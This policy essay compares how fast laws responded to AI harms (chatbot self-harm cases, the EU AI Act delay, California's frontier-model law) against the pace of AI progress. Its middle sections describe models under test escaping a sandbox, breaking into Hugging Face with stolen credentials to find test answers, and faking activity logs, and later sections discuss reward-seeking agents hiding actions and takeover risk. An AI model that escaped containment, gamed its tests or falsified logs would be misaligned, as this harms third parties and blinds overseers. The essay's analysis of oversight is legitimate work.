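In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot, and that his widow blamed the chatbot. The case that drew the most attention in the United States involved a 14-year-old in Florida who died in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of a California teenager sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their son to suicide. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, met OpenAI's chief executive and said he was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

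Two states passed laws within about a year of the Florida lawsuit. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. California's law also requires them to remind children every three hours to take a break and lets people sue over violations.

These laws came before strong evidence that chatbots cause suicides. The cases are disturbing, but they cannot show how often a chatbot causes a death that would not otherwise have happened. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Many of them would have had such thoughts anyway. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year, so a service with 800 million users would have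 roughly 70,000 suicides a year among them even if it had no effect. Some of those people will have talked to the chatbot shortly before they died. Researchers would have to find out whether users die by suicide more often than similar people who do not use the chatbot, or whether particular kinds of reply raise the risk, and the companies hold most of the data. From July 2027, California will require annual reports on how often companion chatbots refer users to crisis services. These will be useful, but they won't show whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide.

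In 2026 the states relied on lawsuits as well as statutes. In January Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle the Florida mother's case and several others. On 1 June Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive over ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's office describes the suit as the first such case by a state (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The legal grounds include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026), none of them written for chatbots. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 13 more bills to protect children from technology (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

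### The EU AI Act and its moving dates

The EU's general law on AI is the best test of whether AI lawmaking has been unusually fast. In *Accountability in AI*, Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues (2021) estimated that the EU had moved from widely discussed principles to a legal proposal about twice as fast on AI as on data protection. They worried that this speed could make the rules ineffective.

The estimate is a passing remark in a paper led by staff of a gambling-software company, and the paper does not show the calculation. For data protection, it cites the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued in 1980, and the directive of 1995. For AI, it cites the OECD's principles of 2019 and the Commission's proposal of 2021. The intervals are 15 years and two years, a difference of much more than twice, but they compare an adopted law with a proposal. "Twice" fits better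 if AI is counted from 2016, after which most published sets of AI principles appeared. AI then took five years to reach a proposal, while data protection took ten, from the OECD's principles of 1980 to the proposal of 1990. AI was clearly faster, but the size of the difference depends on the starting date.

The comparison also stops at the proposal. The table extends it to the date when the last main group of duties applies.

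| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Last main duties apply | Proposal to last main duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Protection Directive | 1990 | October 1995 | October 1998 | About 8 years |
| GDPR | January 2012 | April 2016 | May 2018 | 6 years 4 months |
| AI Act, as adopted | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2027 | 6 years 4 months |
| AI Act, as amended | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028 | 7 years 4 months |

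The EU adopted the AI Act about a year faster than the GDPR but gave companies longer to prepare, so the original timetable was no faster overall. The amendment made it a year slower.

The act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its first bans, for example on certain kinds of social scoring, applied from February 2025, and duties for the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, followed in August 2025. The strictest duties for ordinary businesses concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets welfare benefits. The makers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that already had their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices.

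The amendment moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first group of duties would have begun (Liu, 2026, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*). The Commission's main argument for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The act states its duties in general terms, and the European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into specifications that a company can test its product against. Many companies had also asked for a pause.

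Lawmakers can therefore pass a law and then postpone its full effect. Changing a compliance date is easier than writing the duties. The EU took more than three years to pass the act and about eight months to postpone its central part. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies will be able to make the same argument for another postponement. Delay also lets more systems escape the duties, because the act generally exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design.

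The delay has a reasonable defence. Companies that had to comply without standards might have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety, and the bans and the duties for general-purpose models stayed in place. But people affected by high-risk systems have waited a long time. Percy and colleagues list public protests in 2018 over an opaque Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, and in 2020 over skewed exam grades in Britain. If the new date holds, the EU's duties for software of this kind will apply more than nine years after the Dutch protests began.

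### Laws for frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The EU was the first to set duties for them, and California passed the first American law on its second attempt. The first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, would have required the largest developers to assess whether their products could cause mass deaths, pay for yearly outside audits and be able to shut their models down. According to Mission Local, eight members of Congress from California called the danger "hypothetical". OpenAI opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

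Newsom then convened a group of experts. On 9 July 2025, State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, added the group's recommendations to another bill, Senate Bill 53, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it less than three months later, without the audits or the shutdown requirement in the vetoed bill. Winshell (2025) attributes the weaker text to lobbying by the technology industry in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois has since taken the same approach.

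The California law took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

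Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that the law is meant to collect evidence for later laws. This is a sensible answer to the Collingridge dilemma if the law collects the right evidence.

There were doubts about compliance from the start. Fortune (2026) reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a model with a high cybersecurity risk without the safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI disputed this. In September the group accused OpenAI of not publishing promised risk assessments for newer models, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026). Both remain allegations. California will not publish its first summary of reported incidents until 2027, according to CalMatters (2025), and the public cannot request the reports.

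The federal government acted without a new statute. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order for a voluntary framework under which companies would show the government their best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports to make Anthropic, another leading developer, withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article on the legal site Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. Export controls worked far faster than any rulemaking, but they left no published standard that a company could follow or a court could easily review. They also concerned the release of models, while the year's most serious incident happened during a test inside a company.

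### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and confined them to a "sandbox", an isolated network whose only outside link was a service for fetching software. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the test answers, and broke into its systems with stolen credentials. About 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, took part over roughly two and a half days.

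Hugging Face itself discovered and stopped the attack. It announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. The attack reached five customer datasets, a small loss for an attack of this kind.

California had a law in force on this subject, but a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. The attack might fit the fourth kind, because OpenAI was testing for hacking rather than deception, and Mission Local reports that the agents had faked parts of their activity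 logs. But the state accepted the narrower reading, and the public knows about the attack because the two companies chose to disclose it.

Other responses followed within four months.

| Date in 2026 | Days after OpenAI's announcement | Response in California | Legal basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 August | 20 | Legislators held a hearing | Existing powers |
| 18 September | 59 | The governor told agencies to write AI safety rules | Executive order |
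| 30 September | 71 | The attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI | Existing powers |
| 30 September | 71 | The governor signed a package of AI bills | New statutes |
| 16 November | 118 | The attorney general sued OpenAI | Existing laws on unfair competition and public nuisance |

Only the package of bills required new legislation. Legislators in California normally have to introduce bills by February, so they had probably started on much of the package before the break-in. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents it largely as protections for workers. The September order revived parts of the bill that Newsom had vetoed, but the agencies still have to write the rules. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked the state to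 strengthen the 2025 law. Elsewhere, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from the company.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the most forceful response so far. The state claims that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had told the public about only 27 of them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

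Old laws can cover conduct that nobody foresaw, but they have limits here. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted only the 80 incidents, OpenAI's two legal entities would owe $400,000 between them. The court could count violations in ways that produce a far larger sum, and the state mainly wants an order that would change how OpenAI tests its models. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI promised, so a company that had said less about safety would be harder to sue. The Federal Trade Commission found the same weakness in its privacy cases. A lawsuit also binds no one until a judge rules or the parties settle, and the states took nearly three years to settle their 2023 complaint against Meta.

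Wiener believes that the vetoed bill would have covered the attack, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that it would have started the work on mandatory audits earlier. Both had campaigned for the bill, and nobody can know whether an auditor would have noticed the weak sandbox. Their point about access is stronger, because a legal right to audit would not have left the limits of the investigation to OpenAI. The company let outside researchers investigate only the events of 18 days, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well it had responded.

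### Indicators of governance lag for robots

Most of these dates exist only because journalists or legislators recorded them, and nobody publishes a regular measure of how far AI law is behind. Liu proposes one for "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that use AI to act in the physical world. Liu is concerned with work more than accidents, and divides governance lag into three parts:

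- **Observational lag:** the time until the use of robots and its effects on workers' tasks become reliably visible to the government.
- **Institutional lag:** the time from a verified signal to a substantive response.
- **Distributive lag:** the time from measurable effects on wages, hours or jobs to the arrival of help for the people affected.

A response counts as substantive if it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, or provides funded help. Speeches and early consultations don't count. The lag measured this way would be shorter than the wait for a binding rule, since an inquiry would be enough. Liu also wants to record how much of the activity officials can see, because a government may respond promptly to the few cases that reach it and still be far behind. California's reporting law is an example, since a state that received no report of the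 Hugging Face attack could appear to have no lag.

In Liu's warehouse example, a review would start if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. Liu chose these thresholds for illustration and has not tested them. Nobody has yet measured the three lags, and Liu leaves that to future pilot projects. Measuring them now would be hard because existing statistics cover the number of industrial robots but not the tasks they have taken over.

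### The five dates

| Date | Sexual deepfakes | Chatbots and self-harm | Break-ins by frontier models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First warning | 2017, press reports | 2023, the Belgian case | July 2026, Hugging Face's announcement |
| Strong evidence | 2019, Deeptrace's count | Not reached | August 2026, OpenAI's report and an independent one |
| First binding rule | 2019, Virginia's law | 2025, New York's and California's laws | 2024, the EU AI Act; 2025, California's law |
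| Controlling rule | Too early to judge; the 2025 US act and the 2026 EU ban are candidates | Not reached | Not reached |
| Full effect | 2026, if those laws work | Not reached | Not reached |

The first rules have come much faster for these harms than for older ones. Virginia took 19 months and the chatbot laws about two and a half years, against 11 years for social media, 33 for asbestos in Britain and 51 for leaded petrol. For frontier models, the law came before the first publicly known attack on another company. Part of the difference comes from the choice of cases, since these are harms that legislators noticed, but some of it is probably real. Deepfakes injure people visibly and at once, and legislators who had watched social media spread without rules were readier to act on early warnings.

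The laws came quickly but have not yet brought AI harms under control. The evidence behind the chatbot laws is too thin to show which safeguards would save lives. California's frontier law came early because legislators wrote it for dangers they could only imagine, and its definitions then failed to cover the first serious incident. That mistake may be easy to correct, since California ordered new rules within two months of OpenAI's announcement. The agencies did not face a century-old industry, but by November 2026 they were writing rules for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

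## AI failures measured against the speed of law

For every case, the table gives the first rule that covered a whole country or the whole EU, with earlier local or narrower rules in brackets. Both lags run from the first warning.

| Case | First warning | Strong evidence | First binding rule | Controlling rule | Full effect | Warning to first rule | Warning to controlling rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
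| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1930 | 1931 | 1999 | 2005, with exemptions | 33 years | 101 years |
| Asbestos, US | 1918 | 1930 | 1971 (eight states by 1942) | 2024 | Not reached | 53 years | 106 years |
| Leaded petrol, US | 1922 | 1979 | 1973 (local bans, 1924) | 1973 | 1986, except aviation fuel | 51 years | 51 years |
| Car occupants, US | 1942 | 1950s | 1967 (Wisconsin, 1961) | 1984 | Not reached for belts | 25 years | 42 years |
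| Cigarettes, US | 1939 | 1950 | 1965 | 2009 | Not reached | 26 years | 70 years |
| Cigarettes, Britain | 1939 | 1950 | 1965 | 2007 | Not reached | 26 years | 68 years |
| Online privacy, EU | 1966 | Not reached | 1995 (national laws, 1970s) | 2016 | 2018 | 29 years | 50 years |
| Online privacy, US | 1966 | Not reached | 1998 (credit records, 1970) | Not reached | Not reached | 32 years | 60 years so far |
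| Social media and the young, EU | 2011 | 2022 at the earliest | 2022 | Not reached | Not reached | 11 years | 15 years so far |
| Sexual deepfakes, US | 2017 | 2019 | 2025 (Virginia, 2019) | Too early to judge | 2026 at the earliest | 7½ years | 9 years so far |
| Chatbots and self-harm, US | 2023 | Not reached | 2025, in two states | Not reached | Not reached | About 2½ years | Nearly 4 years so far |
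| Break-ins by frontier models | July 2026 | August 2026 | 2024, EU (California, 2025) | Not reached | Not reached | The law came first | 5 months so far |

In the seven cases with a controlling rule, the rule came between 42 and 106 years after the first warning, with a median of 68. Historians tend to choose slow cases, so these lags are probably longer than usual. The recent cases also look faster partly because less time has passed since their first warnings. A hazard first reported in 2011 cannot yet have waited 42 years for a controlling rule.

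Comparing national rules is fairer, because some American cities also acted quickly on older hazards. Virginia passed its deepfake law 19 months after the first reports, and cities banned leaded petrol about two years after the first warning, though those bans soon lapsed. National law took seven and a half years for deepfakes and between 25 and 53 years for the older American hazards, so the recent response is still clearly faster.

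### The test

A binding rule can limit a failure only if it takes effect within the failure tempo, the time between the first clear sign of the failure and irreversible harm. If *T* is the tempo and *L* is the lag from that first sign to the rule taking effect, the rule has *T* − *L* in which to work. A negative result means the rule takes effect after the harm is irreversible.

The next table sets five measured values of *L*, four from the timing studies and one from the histories, against failures of four lengths.

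| Response | Time needed | One-week failure | Six-month failure | Three-year failure | Fifteen-year failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSHA's quickest standard | 15 months | Too late | Too late | 21 months to spare | 13 years 9 months to spare |
| Average economically significant US rule | 2.4 years | Too late | Too late | 7 months to spare | 12 years 7 months to spare |
| Average OSHA standard | 7 years 9 months | Too late | Too late | Too late | 7 years 3 months to spare |
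| EU control of a chemical | About 10 years | Too late | Too late | Too late | About 5 years to spare |
| Shortest completed history | 42 years | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late |

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took about two and a half days, so an AI failure could be over within a week. An agency with good cause can issue a rule before taking comments, but it must first know what happened. Five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement of the break-in and OpenAI's admission that its own models were responsible. The law can help with a failure this fast only if the relevant rule is already in force and companies are obeying it.

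A six-month failure is also faster than every response in the table. The quickest statute in these histories, the drug law that followed the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, took eight and a half months, so governments would have to rely on powers they already had. California sued OpenAI well within six months, but by December the suit had not changed anyone's legal duties.

A harm that took three years to become permanent would feel gradual to the people living through it. Something that grows by 3% a month looks much the same from one month to the next, yet it nearly triples in three years. There would be time for hearings, a national election and several rounds of studies. But three of the five responses would still be unfinished when the harm became permanent, and the average economically significant rule would be finished with seven months to spare. The 2.4-year average is counted from when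 a rule joins the government's agenda, so an agency that took eight months to notice the problem and decide to act would be too late. A lawsuit or a long compliance period would also make the rule too late. OSHA's quickest standard did not survive a lawsuit.

A rule can take effect before a harm ends but after most of it has happened. If the harm builds at a constant rate for three years, a rule that takes effect after 2.4 years comes when 80% of it has already happened. If the harm instead doubles every six months, only about 44% has happened by then, so the rule could prevent more than half. But the agency would have had to start at the beginning, when the harm was one sixty-fourth of its final size and few people would have thought it urgent.

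If an AI failure takes fifteen years to unfold, ordinary rulemaking has enough time, although the full histories, from first warning to controlling rule, took longer. The first warning about social media came in 2011, so a fifteen-year failure that began then would be ending now, and no law on social media has yet become a controlling rule.

### Doublings during one rulemaking

AI models, unlike asbestos, change while officials are writing rules about them. The most widely used measure of this change comes from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models.

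METR times skilled people on a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then has an AI model try each task several times. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length, in human working time, at which that predicted chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. The AI is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

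The horizon has grown exponentially. METR revised its tests in January 2026 and published three doubling times, each for a trend with a different starting point (METR, 2026). Newsroom coverage of the November update still gives a doubling time of about four months, close to METR's estimate for the period since 2023.

| Trend | Doubling time | Doublings in 2.4 years | Doublings in 7 years 9 months |
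| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 4.5 (about 22-fold) | 14.4 (about 22,000-fold) |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.7 (about 100-fold) | 21.6 (about 3 million-fold) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 9.8 (about 900-fold) | 31.8 (nearly 4 billion-fold) |

At the rate since 2023, about 22 doublings fit inside one average OSHA rulemaking, but the larger multiples are useless as forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models in January, had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Three million times that is a task that would take one person more than 8,000 years of work, and nobody could build such a test or check the answer. The 2019 trend would give about 60 years of work. METR already warned in May that its tests were unreliable above 16 hours. The trend stops being measurable long before the average rule is finished, so the agency has no reliable description of what it will be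 regulating.

An OSHA rulemaking of average length that ended in December 2026 would have begun in March 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the oldest model in METR's data. On its usual schedule, OSHA would have published the formal proposal in September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT. A final rule has to follow from its proposal, so OSHA would then have spent more than three years answering comments on a proposal written for the models of 2023, or started again.

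Doublings of the time horizon do not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. The doubling time seems more robust. When the blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human timings, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons of individual models could shift by a factor of 2.3. The number of doublings during a rulemaking is therefore better supported than any prediction of what a model will be able to do by the end. A longer horizon also does not translate directly into more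 harm.

### Why the old lags may be too pessimistic

Most AI harms so far have appeared within days or months instead of decades, so researchers can gather evidence sooner. But harm that appears quickly does not guarantee quick law. Car crashes injure people at once, yet the United States took 25 years from the first warning to issue national standards. The histories include only one long case in which the harm was immediate, so they provide little evidence of how much time is saved when harm appears sooner.

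Existing statutes are a better reason for optimism. OSHA rarely writes a standard quickly, but the law also requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. GAO gives the example of a large retailer that OSHA cited in 2009 after a holiday crowd crushed one of its workers to death. OSHA did not need to write a rule about crowds first. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic was similar. But general duties work best on hazards that people already understand, and a new kind of AI failure may not count as "recognised" until after it has happened.

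The number of companies also matters. Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a book on global AI governance, that a small number of private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, and when to release it. Regulators can therefore identify every important company, which asbestos inspectors could not do. This may not make the law faster, though. Leaded petrol also had few producers, and Chesterman adds that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals.

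Legislators are also paying attention early. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI accountability, lists several proposals that were before Congress or the states in late 2026. They include bills that would make the largest developers keep a working off switch, report safety incidents or submit models to outside testing before release. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would give expert agencies six months to publish safety standards for each level of hazard.

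Six months is less than half the time OSHA took to issue its quickest standard, and agencies miss more than half of the deadlines Congress sets. Kornbluh therefore wants default rules that take effect automatically if an agency is late, as Congress provided for hazardous waste. This would limit one part of the delay. It would also give a company that disliked the default a reason to want the agency to finish its own rule on time. Congress would have to pass a statute with a default strict enough to matter and sensible enough to enforce. None of these proposals is law.

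Early attention may not be enough for international rules. Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions have needed a crisis, as the League of Nations and the United Nations needed world wars. Chesterman's example of swift action, the Montreal Protocol on ozone, still came 13 years after the first paper on the problem. Existing agreements also leave out many countries. In 2024 the United Nations found that seven countries had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives and 100 had joined none. If a company or model causes harm from one of those 100 countries, the law may take much longer to respond than the table suggests.

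### Why they may be too optimistic

The timing studies assume that the hazard stays roughly the same until the rule is ready. If the hazard changes, a duty to keep revising the rule is a partial remedy. EPA officials told GAO that the Clean Air Act's requirement to review certain air pollution standards regularly had made them easier to issue. OSHA's statute has no such requirement, and some of the agency's health standards are decades old. An AI statute without regular reviews could leave the rule fixed while the models went through several more generations.

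Evidence could also be harder to get than it was for asbestos, because an AI system can tamper with the records of what it did. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their activity logs, and a more capable system could hide its behaviour better. This would lengthen detection, the first stage of the lag, which no study of rulemaking measures. It would also make the tempo hard to know, since it is difficult to tell when a failure began if it left no clear sign.

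Companies control much of the remaining evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 to assess how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the published version omits a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern if speed is the danger, but the removal leaves legislators relying on METR's conclusions without most of the data behind them. Mine inspectors, by contrast, have legal authority to visit every American mine and do so at least twice a year.

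Some AI harm may also be impossible to reverse. A carmaker can recall a faulty car and a refinery can stop adding lead, though the lead already in the soil remains. Once thieves have copied a powerful model, nobody can recall it, and copies can cross borders in minutes. The closest precedent in these histories is the collapse of Asia's vultures. If a loss is permanent, the law's average delay matters less than the chance that the particular failure does its damage before the law responds.

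### How fast people expect failures to be

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, which he called a takeoff, by how long it would take. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which gives political institutions time to adapt, test policies and train experts. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People would have some chance to respond, but they would depend mostly on existing institutions because they would have little time to build new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, which leaves hardly any time to deliberate. Bostrom thought a takeoff, if it happened, would probably be explosive.

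These categories fit the worked numbers fairly well. All the measured agency responses could finish within a slow takeoff, and none could finish within a fast one. But a moderate takeoff covers both the six-month failure, where no new rule could help, and the three-year failure, where a quick agency might succeed.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a more gradual failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). In one version, people use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or reported crime, and the measures slowly drift away from what people want. Companies' reported results improve while they manipulate their customers. Laws appear to address real problems, and voters become less able to tell whether they do. Because the indicators look good, informed people disagree about whether anything is wrong. In the other version, AI systems that seek influence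 behave well until a shock, such as a war or a natural disaster, and then many fail together.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes the related argument that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if no AI system ever turns against anyone. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, would have less reason to listen to citizens. Each institution also affects the others, so if people lose influence over one, the rest become harder to correct.

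A gradual loss of influence of this kind might take fifteen years or longer, which would put it within reach of ordinary law on the simple test. But the test counts from a clear sign, and a gradual loss may not produce one that most people accept. Online privacy is the nearest match in the histories, since experts still disagree about what counts as harm. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also implies that the delay would grow, because legislatures would become less responsive to the people being harmed. The slow pace would therefore help less than the simple test implies.

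In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that rate, the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would fit into little more than one day. In the time OSHA takes to make an average rule, technology would advance as much as it ordinarily does in 78 years, and even during the quickest rulemaking it would advance by more than twelve years' worth. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not think people can leave every problem to more capable AI, because some decisions would come before such AI was available or trustworthy. They therefore want governments to prepare for several problems at once, including new weapons and the concentration of power.

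Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much longer timeline. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and changing how people work. They argue that the last stage usually takes decades, partly because organisations move slowly in areas where mistakes are dangerous. If harm grows as use spreads, regulators will have most of those decades to respond.

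By November 2026 the same researchers expected AI abilities to keep improving quickly, but still argued that human and organisational change would limit how fast AI transforms society. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticises both people who treat existing institutions as fixed and people who assume that superintelligence would sweep all obstacles aside. In its example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so the useful question is how to make testing faster and still safe. The paper recommends more investment in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures, and describes it as the most neglected defence.

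### Christiano's warning of 2026

Christiano now warns of a much faster failure than the gradual one he described in 2019. OpenAI appointed him to its nonprofit board in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). In *personal statement on joining the openai board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but said these numbers were a way to communicate his beliefs and had no precise model behind them.

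Christiano gave two reasons. The first was that AI might soon automate AI research, with each better AI helping to build the next. OpenAI had predicted that it might have the necessary abilities within 18 months, and Christiano's own estimate ranged from several months to several years. He thought the first six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which is roughly twenty times the usual pace. His second reason was that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He cited recent incidents as evidence that this was more than a theoretical possibility.

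Christiano sounded more worried in a podcast on 16 November. He said the chance of AI disempowering humanity within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and higher if companies took no precautions that slowed them down much (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This is probably higher than the 4% estimate, though the two are not directly comparable because he gave only an order of magnitude in the podcast. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if development did not slow. He also doubted that risk assessment and governance were mature enough to notice a failure and respond. Kornbluh's summary, a "meaningful risk" of an AI takeover in six to 12 months, combines a phrase from the September statement with the time span from the podcast.

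A failure within Christiano's six-month window would take less time than any of the measured rulemakings. So he puts much of his hope in steps companies can take without waiting for a law, such as slowing development and sharing evidence about risks. In the podcast he argued they should pause algorithmic progress until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. He also thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would need coordination between governments, which is the slowest kind of rulemaking in these histories.

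### The facts that divide them

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can speed up its own development, and by how much. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. At double speed, a 2.4-year rulemaking covers almost five years of progress at the old pace. METR's estimate is strong evidence that the feedback loop has begun, but twice the usual speed is still far below Christiano's twenty times.

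How long the law has to respond also depends on the kind of work AI can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that AI's research abilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents. If choosing good research questions remains hard for AI, research will move only as fast as people can direct it, and the law will have years to respond. If the gap closes, as other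 gaps have, the main reason to expect a slower pace will be gone.

In the interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, about fourteen years away, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median would leave enough time to issue the average OSHA standard, but Kokotajlo's date would leave time for none of the legal responses measured here. Both still think a 20% chance is enough to require a serious plan.

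AI failures also differ in whether they depend on adoption. Biased hiring software hurts people only after employers buy it, so slow adoption limits the damage and gives legislators time. The attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was testing internally, so it didn't depend on customers adopting them. Loss of control inside a laboratory wouldn't depend on adoption either. Robots show that one technology can follow both patterns. Liu expects the cost of machines, safety certification and the redesign of workplaces to slow their spread, but points out that once they are installed, a software update could change all of them faster than regulators can react. Narayanan and Kapoor's timeline of decades may therefore be a good guide to AI in hospitals and offices but a poor one to AI in the companies that build it.

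People also disagree about whether a dangerous failure would give a warning first. Smaller incidents could start the clock early enough for a three-year or fifteen-year response, as the break-in at Hugging Face has in California. Christiano fears that systems would hide the signs, or that companies would see them and find it too costly to stop. The past is least helpful on this question because lead and asbestos had no ability to hide their harms, although the companies that sold them sometimes did so.
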